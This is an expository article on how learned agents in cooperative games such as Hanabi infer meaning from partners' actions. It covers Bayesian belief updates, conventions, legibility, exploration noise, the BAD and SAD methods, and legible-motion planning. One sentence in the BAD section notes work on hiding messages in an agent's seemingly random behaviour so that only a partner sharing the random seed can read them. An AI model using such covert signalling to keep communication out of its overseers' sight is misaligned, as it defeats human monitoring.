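# Learned agents that read each other's actions: legibility to partners, efficient play, and what humans can understand

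## How one agent learns something from another agent's action

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs that choose actions) learn by trial and error to do a task together for a shared reward. Often they have no separate channel for messages, so an agent can find out what a partner knows or intends only by watching the partner's moves. Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

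In a two-player card game, Ann can see Ben's hand but Ben cannot. Ann points to one of Ben's cards and names its colour, green. Under the rules, Ben now knows that this card is green and that his other cards are not. He does not know its number, so he cannot tell whether it is safe to play. But if both players expect a colour hint only for a card that is ready to play, Ben also learns that the card is playable, and he plays it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to separate two things Ben might learn. The card's colour is *grounded information*, which is what an action reveals by the rules of the game alone, regardless of who took it and why. Ben's knowledge that the card is playable depends on a *convention*, a shared regularity that gives an action meaning beyond its grounded information.

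Ann's *policy* is the rule that maps everything she has seen to her next action. In a learned agent, this rule is usually a neural network. Ben, the *observer*, infers something from her action. His *belief* is a probability distribution over what he cannot see, here the faces of his own cards. They swap roles on the next turn.

### The rules of Hanabi

Two to five people can play. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. Players hold five cards each in a game of two or three, and four cards each in a larger game. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, which makes 25 the maximum. On each turn a player does one of these:

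- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches. At least one card must match. A hint costs one of the team's eight information tokens, and with no tokens left nobody can hint.
- **Discard.** The player throws away one of their own cards, face up, and the team gets one token back. Nobody may discard while the team has all eight.
- **Play.** The player puts down one of their own cards, whether or not they know what it is. If it is the next card in its colour it joins the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

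After discarding or playing a card, the player draws a new one. Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when the team finishes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or one round after somebody draws the last card. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0. Much of the earlier research instead counted the cards already on the stacks, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

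The tokens make the game interesting to researchers. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, using eight starting tokens, up to 17 usable tokens from discards, and four from completed stacks. The team wants to play 25 cards, and a player must know both the colour and number of a card to identify it fully. One hint can cover several cards, but there are still too few hints to identify every card fully. Good teams get further by inferring why a teammate chose a move, as well as seeing what the move did.

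### The setting in symbols

Researchers model games like this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Amato (2024) gives in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, it consists of the following parts:

- a set of agents, I, and a set of states, S, where a state is the whole truth about the world (in Hanabi all the hands, the order of the undrawn deck, the stacks, discards, tokens and lives);
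- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of possible observations Ωᵢ;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the agents' joint action a moves the world from state s to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), the same for all agents;
- an observation function O, the probability of what each agent sees after a joint action;
- a horizon H, the number of steps until the end, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less (most work needs only one of the two).

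Each agent remembers its own history hᵢ of actions and observations. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history, and the joint policy is the set of all these policies. *Efficient play* gets the highest reward, regardless of what it reveals. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2020) adds the condition that each agent's observations include its teammate's last action. Hanabi meets this condition, and everything below depends on it.

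Nobody computes the best joint policy exactly except in tiny problems. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that with two or more agents the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so the running time most likely grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. The growth comes from the number of possible policies. With |Ω| possible observations per step, |A| actions and H steps, an agent can meet about |Ω|^H histories and must choose an action for each. It therefore has about |A|^(|Ω|^H) policies, and the team must search over combinations of these.

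So researchers train agents instead. The standard method is *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it, and is then tested with those same partners. Most methods also use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, agents may share anything that helps them learn, including network parameters, each other's policies and the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato, who notes that nobody has formally defined this paradigm, takes it to include any training that uses information agents will lack during play.

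### Reading an action with Bayes' rule

Let x stand for one complete way the hidden facts could be, h for what Ben had seen before Ann's turn, and a for her action. Write h_A(x) for what Ann would have seen if x were true. Hu and Foerster give the correct update, which is Bayes' rule:

P(x | h, a) = π_A(a | h_A(x)) · P(x | h) / Σ_y π_A(a | h_A(y)) · P(y | h)

The sum in the denominator runs over every possibility y and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The posterior probability of some hidden facts is therefore proportional to their prior probability times the probability that the partner would take this action given those facts. To apply the rule, Ben considers each hand he might be holding, works out what Ann would see, and reweights the hand by how likely she would then be to name green. Hands in which naming green would have picked out different cards get probability zero, and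 this part of the update is grounded. Any further change comes from differences in how likely Ann is to give this hint across the remaining hands.

In an invented example, the green 1 is on the table, Ben can see no other green card, and Ann's green hint touches exactly one of his five cards. Nine green cards are unaccounted for: two each of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the 5. Only a 2 is playable, so on grounded information alone Ben's card is playable with probability 2/9, or 22%. How much more Ben can infer from the hint depends on Ann's policy.

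| Ann's policy | Chance she names green if the card is playable | Chance if it is not | Ben's belief that it is playable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of Ben's cards at random, then names its colour or number by coin toss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22% |
| Mostly uses colour for cards to play now | 0.8 | 0.1 | 70% |
| Mostly uses colour for cards to keep | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3% |

Ben sees the same cards and the same hint in every row, but the policy behind the hint differs. If he assumes the wrong row, he will lose a life or a good card. An observer therefore needs some model of the policy that produced an action to learn anything from it beyond its grounded part. Hu, Lerer and colleagues make the same point formally: an agent's belief given its history is undefined until one specifies which policy the players followed up to that point.

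They also define a *grounded belief* for an observer who does not guess at the partner's reasons for acting. It weights each possibility by its prior probability and by the probability of each observation the agent received, B_G(x) ∝ P(x) · ∏ₜ P(oₜ | x). Ignoring the partner's reasons loses nothing with the random hinter in the table. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for losing nothing, which is that the partner's choice depends on the hidden cards only through the response it produces, meaning which cards the hint touches or which card a play turns up. Even a player who chooses at random among all *legal* hints slightly violates this condition, because a hint must match at least one card and so the number of legal hints depends on the hand.

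Ann should choose her hint with Ben's reading in mind, but his reading depends on what he thinks she would do. This leads to beliefs about beliefs, with no obvious place to stop. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) avoids this regress by using a public belief, computed only from what all players can see, so that everyone arrives at the same one. After each move, the method samples possible private hands from that belief and keeps those in which the acting player's policy would have chosen the move. Hu and Foerster leave the calculation to a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past forward, and they expect its result to be less accurate than the exact belief. Bayes' rule is better taken as the standard for a perfect reader than as a description of what trained networks compute. Even a perfect reader gets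 weaker evidence during training, when partners make some moves at random to explore.

### What makes a meaning conventional

David Lewis's 1969 account of convention is the usual starting point in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises a convention in his sense as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms and expects the others to, everyone prefers to conform if nearly all the others do, and a different regularity would have worked if people had settled on it. Driving on the right is the standard example. "Colour means play" also fits, since "colour means keep" could have worked instead.

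Lewis also requires all of this to be common knowledge in the group, which is hard to apply to a pair of neural networks. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses a less demanding definition based on Lewis's, in which a convention is a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. This definition suits both learned agents and people.

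People often teach their conventions. The H-Group, a community of Hanabi players, uses conventions that can't be worked out from the game's rules, and it asks newcomers to spend about an hour on its *Beginner's Guide* before joining a game. The group distinguishes a Play Clue, which means that a card is playable now, from a Save Clue, which protects a card from being discarded. According to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a Save Clue may only go to the oldest card that no hint has yet touched. So "green" on a newer card means that the card is playable now, but on that oldest card it may instead mean that the card should not be discarded.

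Other meanings fall somewhere in between. Bard and colleagues observe that complete beginners hint at playable cards, and play cards they have only partly identified, in their very first game, without being taught to. They assume that a teammate had a sensible reason for the hint. The same reasoning supports a more complex move that players call a finesse. In a four-player game, Ann tells Cem that he holds a 2. His 2 is red, and no red 1 is on the table, but the white stack is ready for a 2, so Cem is likely to take his card for a white 2 and play it by mistake. Ben, who plays before Cem, sees this and reasons that the hint makes sense only if he himself holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays that card, and Cem can then play the red 2, so the team gets two cards onto the table for one hint token.

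The guess that the red 1 is Ben's newest card looks like an arbitrary convention, while the rest looks much more like good inference. Several philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and that seems right for Hanabi. The degree matters in practice because a stranger has some chance of working out a meaning that follows from sensible play, but almost none of guessing one that could as easily have been the opposite.

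### Four observers

If an observer reads an action using a model of the agent's policy, then whether the action can be read depends on the observer. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of planning research, traces failures of interpretation to differences between the agent and the observer's model of it, which may be wrong about the agent's goals, beliefs or abilities. Interpretation also depends on the observer's reasoning power.

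The *training partner* can interpret the agent's actions most easily because it has adapted to that agent's policy throughout training. Where the agents share parameters, as in Hu and Foerster's work, it runs the same network. The two agents can use any code, however odd, as long as both follow it.

An *independently trained agent* has learned the same game, possibly with the same algorithm, but may have settled on a different convention, such as "colour means keep". Researchers call pairing such agents cross-play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues aim at *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating well with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter. They point out that arbitrary conventions cannot be a good solution to this problem.

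A *human teammate* is another kind of unfamiliar partner, one who has common sense and a limited memory and may know the H-Group's clue conventions. People also tend, according to the same paper, to reason only a few steps deep about what others think, whereas conventions learned in self-play can require any number of steps.

The *analyst* is a researcher who studies a policy afterwards, from outside the game. The analyst can look at every hand, replay a position with one card changed, and inspect the network or the code. This gives the analyst far more evidence than any teammate has, and there is also far more time to study it. But the analyst usually wants to find the general rule, while a teammate only needs to know what to do next.

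If one of these observers understands an agent's actions, that is only weak evidence that the others will. Suppose two agents learn to use "green" to mean "discard your oldest card". The training partner understands it perfectly, but an unfamiliar agent or a person is misled. An analyst might find the rule quickly or never, depending on how the policy stores it.

### Legible and transparent

Behaviour is *legible* to an observer if that observer can infer the agent's goal or private information from it. The term comes from robotics, where the observer is usually inferring a destination. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, write the inference as P(g | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | g) · P(g), where g is a goal and ξ is the part of the path seen so far. This is Bayes' rule again, with goals in place of cards. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020)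 treats legibility as maximising the probability that the observer assigns to the agent's real goal.

Legible behaviour can be less efficient. In an example from Faria and colleagues, an agent heads for one apple among several. The shortest route passes close to the other apples and leaves the agent's target unclear, while the legible route swings away from them. Legible behaviour may also be unexpected. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish legibility from explicability, where the plan matches the expectations of an observer who knows the goal, and from predictability, where that observer can tell which plan will follow.

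A policy is *transparent* if a human analyst can read its internal computation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes the strictest version, simulatability, which requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. A weaker version requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive explanation. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) finds no settled definition of an interpretable policy, but reports that researchers agree on simulatability as the underlying idea. A model's form alone does not determine whether it is transparent. Lipton argues that a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

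The literature uses "transparent" in more than one sense. Some planning papers call a plan transparent when it reveals the agent's goal, and Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as the same thing as legible. Transparency can also mean that people can follow how the agent works inside, and an agent can have this property without being legible, or be legible without having it. A robot that walks straight to the only door on its side of the room is legible to anyone watching, even if its network has millions of parameters that nobody can follow. A ten-line program that signals through an arbitrary code is transparent to anyone who has the listing but illegible to a teammate who doesn't. Human players are legible without being transparent. Lipton observes that people have none of the forms of transparency he describes, yet Ben can still read Ann's hint.

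## How random exploration hides the meaning of actions

Ben assumes that Ann chose her hint for a reason, but an agent in training often acts without one. It finds good moves by trial and error, so on some turns it has to take an action other than the one it currently rates best, usually one picked at random. Ann's network may learn something about the game from the random move, but Ben gets no evidence about his cards from it beyond what the rules reveal, and he generally can't tell it from a move she chose deliberately.

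The problem is worse because Ben is learning at the same time. If many of the green hints he sees are accidents, his network learns to give green hints little weight, and Ann's network then earns little reward for hinting carefully. Hu and Foerster distinguish this problem from the familiar difficulties of training several agents together, such as working out whose action earned the reward. An agent that learns alone doesn't face this problem, because nobody is trying to interpret its moves.

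### How much a random move blurs the reading

Hu and Foerster work with Q-learning, in which an agent estimates, for every action, the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and plays its best afterwards. The action with the highest estimate is the *greedy action*. Under a common exploration rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes its greedy action with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it draws one at random from all |U| available actions, the greedy one included. Write a*(x) for Ann's greedy action if the hidden facts are x, and 1[…] for a term that equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero when it doesn't. The chance that Ann takes action a is then

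π_A(a | h_A(x)) = (1 − ε) · 1[a = a*(x)] + ε/|U|

The first term depends on the hidden facts and the second does not. Putting both into Bayes' rule gives Ben's belief after he sees the action:

P(x | h, a) = ((1 − ε) · 1[a = a*(x)] + ε/|U|) · P(x | h) / ((1 − ε) · m + ε/|U|)

Here m is the probability, before Ann moved, that a would be her greedy action. With ε = 0, Ben strikes out every possibility in which Ann would have preferred something else. With any larger ε, he can strike out none of them on these grounds. The formula is easier to interpret after a rearrangement:

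P(x | h, a) = λ · P(x | h, a was greedy) + (1 − λ) · P(x | h), with λ = (1 − ε) · m / ((1 − ε) · m + ε/|U|)

The weight λ is the probability that Ann meant the move. Ben's new belief is a weighted average of what he would conclude from a deliberate move and what he already believed. Hu and Foerster describe this posterior as blurred, and at ε = 1 it equals the prior.

Suppose Ann sees one of two equally likely cards and can take one of three actions. Her greedy action is the first if she sees card 1 and the third if she sees card 2. Ben sees her take the first action.

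| ε | Chance of this action with card 1 | Chance with card 2 | Ben's confidence in card 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

At ε = 0.3 the signal is still fairly good, and at ε = 0.9 it is little better than a coin toss. But the loss of information also depends on m, and two equally likely cards are a mild case. In two-player Hanabi an agent has 20 possible actions: it can play or discard any of five cards, or name any of five colours or five numbers. Ignoring what the rules reveal, suppose ε = 0.1. If Ben thought beforehand that a certain hint had a 50% chance of being Ann's best move, then after seeing it he can be 99% confident that it is. If he thought the chance was only 1%, he can be at most 65% confident. Ben would learn the most from signals that Ann reserves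 for rare situations, but random moves also obscure those signals most easily.

These figures are for a perfect reader who knows ε and Ann's greedy policy exactly. A network has to estimate both from the same noisy games while Ann's policy keeps changing, so it will normally read her actions less accurately.

### A game where signalling has to beat a safe choice

Foerster and colleagues built a two-step game to study this kind of communication in isolation. Each player receives card 1 or card 2 with equal chance and sees only that card. The first player chooses A, B or C. The second player sees this choice and also chooses A, B or C. Both receive the same payoff. Each cell below lists the payoffs for the second player's choice of A, B and C, in that order.

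| First player's card | First player's action | Second player holds card 1 | Second player holds card 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 1 | B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| 1 | C | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 | A | 0, 0, 10 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 2 | B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| 2 | C | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |

If both players always choose B, they get 8 whatever their cards are. To get 10, the first player has to choose A or C, and the second has to answer with A if the two cards match and C if they differ. The second player knows only one of the cards, so the first player's action has to reveal the other. The code "C for card 1, A for card 2" earns 10 on every deal. The opposite code earns 0 on one deal in four and averages 7.5, which is less than the 8 from always choosing B.

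After a signal, a second player who is right about the first player's card with probability p scores 10p on average, which beats the safe 8 only if p is above 0.8. According to the table of ε values, signals average 8.9 points at ε = 0.3, match the safe pair's 8 at ε = 0.5, and average 5.7 at ε = 0.9. The second player's random moves also make signalling less worthwhile for the first player, because a wrong answer to a signal scores 0 while a wrong answer to B still scores 4. If the second player explores at rate ε but otherwise answers perfectly, signalling again stops being worthwhile for the first player at ε = 0.5.

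The 80% threshold applies to the team's choice between signalling and playing safe. Once the first player has chosen A or C, the second player has no safe answer left and should choose the more likely card, even if its probability is only 57%. In Hanabi, however, Ben can ignore a hint and do something else if he doubts it was deliberate, so Ann's hint may achieve nothing.

Learning is even harder at the start of training, when both players choose at random. The first player then earns 5.33 on average from B and at most 3.33 from A or C, so trial and error favours B. An agent that mostly plays B gives its partner few signals to learn from.

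### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Their agents learn by policy gradients, so training adjusts the action probabilities directly. Exploration requires those probabilities to be spread out, but communication requires them to be concentrated, so that each action indicates particular hidden facts. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) achieves both by drawing a random rule for choosing the action, instead of a random action, and every player knows which rule it drew.

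The method imagines a coordinator who sees only what is public. Each turn goes as follows.

1. The coordinator takes the current public belief about the players' private cards.
2. From this belief, the coordinator's network draws a *deterministic partial policy*. This is a complete list of instructions for the player whose turn it is, with one action for every private observation that player might have. In the matrix game, "with card 1 choose C, with card 2 choose A" is one of the first player's nine possible lists.
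3. The player looks up what they actually see and takes the action on the list.
4. Everyone rules out the private observations for which the list gives a different action, and the result is the next public belief.

The players don't need a real coordinator during play. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) point out in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that each player can carry a copy of the coordinator, and that identical copies given the same public information produce the same instructions. The random draw in step 2 would make those instructions differ, so the players agree on a random seed before the game and all draw the same list. Chen and Gündüz (2026) use the same principle in *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* to hide messages in an agent's behaviour. An action that looks random to outsiders can still inform an observer who shares the random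 draw.

The update in step 4 contains no ε. The list specifies what the first player would have done with other cards, which determines how much the action reveals. If the network draws "choose A with either card", the second player knows that A reveals nothing this time. If it draws a useful code, the second player can decode the action with certainty, even if the team has never tried that code before. The team therefore explores whole codes together, whereas ε-greedy agents find the parts of a code separately.

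This takes a lot of computation. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of private observations, and two-player Hanabi starts from about 62 trillion possible pairs of hands. Foerster and colleagues make the lists manageable by choosing the action for each private observation independently. They also store a separate probability distribution for each card, which ignores how the cards constrain one another. For example, Ann and Ben cannot both hold the only red 5. The method therefore runs 100 rounds of corrections to make the distributions more consistent. It updates the belief by sampling 3,000 possible hands in training and 20,000 in the final test games. Training took 16.3 billion steps and used a population of 30 agents, in which weaker agents periodically copied stronger ones.

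The resulting agent, BAD, averaged 24.17 points in two-player Hanabi and got a perfect 25 in 58.6% of games. A recurrent network without the Bayesian reading of actions, trained for longer, averaged 23.92 and got a perfect score in 47.5%. In these results, a team keeps its points after losing its third life. Under the published rules, where it doesn't, BAD's average drops to 23.92. The gain in average score is small, but the agent's beliefs show that it had learned to signal. About 40% of the information players had about their cards came from conventions, and the rest came from hints and card counting.

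According to Sokota and colleagues, BAD also cannot solve its own test game, the matrix game above, which is small enough for a computer to try every policy. They ran plain Q-learning over complete instruction lists, with exact beliefs, on that game and five others of similar size, and it solved all six. Exploring over shared rules therefore seems sound. BAD's beliefs were exact in the matrix game too, so the fault probably lies in how it searches. It chooses each entry on the list independently and improves the choices by small steps, which can leave the team stuck with a code that no single change improves.

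### The Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster designed the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) to get the same benefit without the belief calculation. Because training is centralised, Ben can see and learn from Ann's greedy action even when she explores by taking a different one.

On each training step, Ann's network rates all her actions. Suppose naming green comes out on top, but the exploration rule makes her discard a card. The game carries out the discard. On his next step Ben's network receives the usual observation, which includes the discard, along with one extra input that says Ann's greedy action was to name green. The discard still affects the game and teaches Ann's network what discarding leads to, while Ben's network learns what it means when Ann prefers to name green. If Ben reads the extra input perfectly, his update is

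P(x | h, a*) ∝ 1[a*(x) = a*] · P(x | h)

This is the unblurred posterior, which does not depend on ε. SAD's recurrent network learns to approximate it from experience, without sampling hands or using a model of the game's rules.

The extra input would be cheating in a real game, where Ann can't tell Ben which action she would have preferred. After training, though, the agents stop exploring, so the action Ann takes is always her greedy action, which the rules let Ben see. He copies it into the extra input, and his network gets the same kind of information as before without a private channel. Where agents see only the effects of each other's actions, Hu and Foerster suggest training a separate model to infer the action from those effects, though they did not test this.

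SAD removes only the random part of the noise. Ann's greedy action still changes as her network learns, so a preference for naming green may mean one thing early in training and something else later. Ben always sees her current preference, but he has to keep relearning what it implies.

### What the greedy action added

In the matrix game, independent Q-learning, where each agent treats its partner as part of the environment, averaged about 9.5, roughly the same as BAD. Adding the partner's greedy action as an input raised the average to 9.97 over 100 runs. If every run ended at either 8 or 10, then about a quarter of the teams settled for the safe pair without this input, and one or two in a hundred did with it.

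For Hanabi, Hu and Foerster trained each method 13 times for each number of players. SAD adds only the greedy input to value decomposition networks (VDN), which learn a single estimate for the team as the sum of one estimate per player. The difference between their scores is therefore the effect of the greedy input. The table gives mean scores under the published rules, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

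| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 (43.9%) | 23.02 (26.2%) | 21.99 (10.2%) | 20.60 (2.3%) |
| VDN | 23.83 (45.0%) | 23.71 (41.2%) | 23.03 (23.6%) | 21.18 (2.3%) |
| SAD | 23.87 (47.9%) | 23.69 (41.1%) | 23.27 (29.4%) | 22.06 (7.2%) |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.02 (54.4%) | 23.56 (40.8%) | 22.78 (20.8%) | 21.47 (2.9%) |

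SAD beats independent Q-learning for every number of players, but much of the improvement comes from VDN. With three players, all of it comes from VDN, and the greedy input adds nothing. Hu and Foerster report significant gains over their baselines, in mean score or perfect games, for two, four and five players. Compared with VDN alone, only the five-player gain is clear. Going by their standard errors, that gain of 0.88 points is more than three times the uncertainty in the difference. With two and four players, the gains in mean score are about as large as their uncertainty, and the gains in perfect games are about 1.7 times their uncertainty.

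The exploration rates may explain why the effect was so much smaller than in the matrix game. Eighty processes generated the Hanabi games, each with its own fixed ε. The highest ε was 10%, and by the formula in the paper only 12 of the 80 were above 1%. Most training games therefore contained few random moves, which left little ambiguity for SAD to remove. With five players, each agent has four partners to interpret between its own turns, so even rare random moves could do more harm. That doesn't explain why there was no effect with three players, and Hu and Foerster don't explain it either.

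The auxiliary task was meant to help agents decode the greedy action by also training the network to predict whether each of the agent's own cards was playable, discardable or of unknown status. With two players, it raised the share of perfect games from 47.9% to 54.4%. With more players, it lowered the mean score, slightly for three and by about half a point for four and five. With five players, it also erased most of SAD's gain in perfect games. The five-player runs with the task varied less and were sometimes ahead during training, but they finished lower. It is not known why the task hurt with more players. Part of the difference may reflect how fast the methods learn, since the runs for three to five players were still improving after 72 hours.

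SAD needed far less computing power than BAD and ran on one machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics cards. Its best two-player run with the auxiliary task scored 24.08, against 23.92 for BAD under the same rules. However, BAD had trained under the more lenient scoring, and it still won more games outright.

Later work showed that agents could do as well without the greedy input. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares SAD with a version of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, in which a second network that sees all the cards helps to judge moves during training. PPO's average was slightly higher for two, three and four players, and with five it was 23.04 against SAD's 22.06. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) have since reported higher averages, from 24.41 to 24.86, in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*,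 using agents that also search ahead during play.

A clear view of the partner's intentions also doesn't help much if the team never finds a good code. Sokota and colleagues tested this with a trading game. Each of two players gets one of 12 items, sends the other player one of 12 signals, and then privately names the trade they want. They score only if both name the correct trade. Twelve signals are exactly enough for 12 items, but SAD did not find a perfect code in any of 32 runs. A method that searches over whole instruction lists, as BAD does, found a perfect code in 30 of 32. Hand-written Hanabi programs had already reached near-perfect scores with three to five players by using codes in which each hint informs every teammate at once. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD scores lower than these programs because it does nothing specific to explore possible conventions.

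### Legible only inside the team

Both methods make actions easier to read for partners who train together, but neither gives an agent a reason to make its actions clear to anyone else. In BAD, every agent decodes a move with the exact list of instructions that produced it, and in SAD the partners share one network. An arbitrary code that works therefore earns as much reward as a sensible one.

One result is BAD's best-known convention, in which naming red or yellow usually means that the partner's *newest* card is playable, whatever its colour. Foerster and colleagues found that the partner plays that card next in more than 80% of cases. The signal is very useful because a player normally knows least about the newest card. But the five colours have identical roles in the rules, so nothing about the game suggests using red and yellow this way, and a newcomer who heard "red" would look at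 the red cards.

Exploration noise may even work against such codes. An arbitrary signal helps only if partners send and interpret it reliably, and frequent random moves make that harder. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) trained Hanabi agents with an unusually strong reward for randomness and then had them play greedily. In two-player games, separately trained agents cooperated almost as well as training partners did, and the added randomness in training barely lowered scores. Agents trained with less randomness did badly with partners they hadn't trained with. SAD shields the observing partner from random moves, so it may also reduce the pressure to develop signals that a stranger could work out.

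## How an agent is rewarded for revealing its goal

BAD and SAD reward a team only for its score, so any signalling is a by-product. Other methods reward signalling directly. In their tasks, one agent usually knows something simple, such as which exit the team should use, and its partner has to infer this from the agent's movements. The agent gets an extra reward for making the inference easy. Calculating this reward requires a model of how the partner interprets movements, and the methods differ mainly in that model.

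### Legible motion and predictable motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) treat legibility and predictability as inferences in opposite directions. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal early from the path, while predictable motion follows the path that an observer who already knows the goal expects. Their experiments with people confirmed that the two can conflict. For example, a robot that reaches in a straight line for one of two cups moves predictably, but its hand stays close to both cups for much of the way, so its goal is hard to infer early.

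Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect efficient behaviour. Write ξ for the path so far, C(ξ) for its cost, and C\* for the cost of the cheapest route between two points. In the form that Faria and colleagues give, the probability of the path under goal g is

P(ξ | g) = exp(−C(ξ) − C\*(now → g)) / exp(−C\*(start → g))

A path is unlikely under a goal if it wastes effort on the way there. Bayes' rule then gives the observer's belief about the goal. The cost already spent, C(ξ), is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. How much probability a goal gains therefore depends only on how much closer the agent has come to it.

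In an invented example, two cups stand 10 units ahead of the robot, 2 units to the right and 2 units to the left. The cost of a path is its length, and both cups are equally likely to be the goal at first. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup, and it gets there in two straight segments that meet 5 units ahead of its starting point.

| Route | Observer's belief in the right-hand cup at the midpoint | Total length |
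|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 68% | 10.2 |
| Through a point 4 units to the right | 92% | 11.8 |
| Through a point 8 units to the right | 97% | 17.2 |

A moderate detour reveals much about the agent's goal and makes the route 16% longer. A larger detour reveals little more, but the formula still scores it higher because it has no penalty for exaggeration. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits how surprising the motion may become, because people grew less confident about the goal beyond that limit. The usual legibility score also gives more weight to the early part of the path, since a goal that becomes clear only at the end is of little use to a partner.

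### Planning with the observer's belief

A robot arm usually moves where its planner sends it, but in many tasks actions have uncertain results. In *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, Miura and Zilberstein (2020) handle such tasks with a Legible MDP. An MDP is a decision problem like the Dec-POMDP, but with one agent that sees the whole state. The Legible MDP adds the observer's belief to the state, so the agent plans over both where it is and what the observer thinks it wants. The observer updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every action. At each step, the agent's reward is the negative of the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal.

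Their observer assumes that the agent chooses actions by a *softmax*, which gives action a in state s a probability proportional to exp(η · Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the action's Q-value, the quantity that Q-learning estimates. An agent with a large η nearly always picks the action with the highest Q-value, and one with η = 0 picks at random.

Miura and Zilberstein show that the best legible action depends on what the observer already believes. An agent has a reason to make a detour to reveal its goal only while the observer is unsure of it. They also show that a policy that maximises only legibility can be arbitrarily bad at the task. In their example, a driver at a junction speeds up to show an oncoming car that it will not give way. If the driver maximised only legibility, it might not stop when the car in front slowed down. They therefore let the agent choose only actions whose Q-value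 is within a margin δ of the best one. The margin applies at every step, so small losses can add up over a long route.

The same approach can also reward predictability and explicability. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, keep the observer's belief as part of the planning problem and change only what the belief is about. For predictability, the observer bets on the agent's next action, and the agent's reward is minus the probability that the bet fails. For explicability, they add an imaginary goal that stands for random behaviour, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the probability the observer assigns to that goal. Their observer may also see only part of what happens. The agent knows what the observer can see, so it can choose a path that keeps it in view when its movements are informative.

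### The Policy Legible MDP

Beliefs are continuous, so a planner that includes them in the state has far more states to consider. Faria and colleagues avoid this in *Guess what I'm doing* (2022) with the Policy Legible MDP, in which the observer forgets everything but the current state and action. Each possible goal n has its own optimal Q-values, Q\*ₙ. If all the goals are equally likely beforehand, an agent with goal n receives

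r_leg(s, a) = exp(η · Q\*ₙ(s, a)) / Σₘ exp(η · Q\*ₘ(s, a))

The score is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal after seeing one action. With two goals and η = 1, a direct move that has a Q-value of 5 for both goals scores e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁵) = 0.5. A detour that has a Q-value of 4.5 for the true goal and 3.0 for the other scores 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82. The detour earns the agent half a point less task reward but makes the true goal much clearer.

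Once the Q-values are known, the agent has an ordinary MDP to solve. The reward depends only on the gap between the Q-values, so a move with values of 0 and −3 would score 0.95 and beat the detour, although it is much worse for the task. The rewards are also always positive, so if the episode ended at the goal, the agent could collect more by lingering somewhere its goal was obvious. Reaching the goal therefore has to be worth at least as much as lingering, which a designer can ensure by letting the agent stay at the goal and keep collecting rewards.

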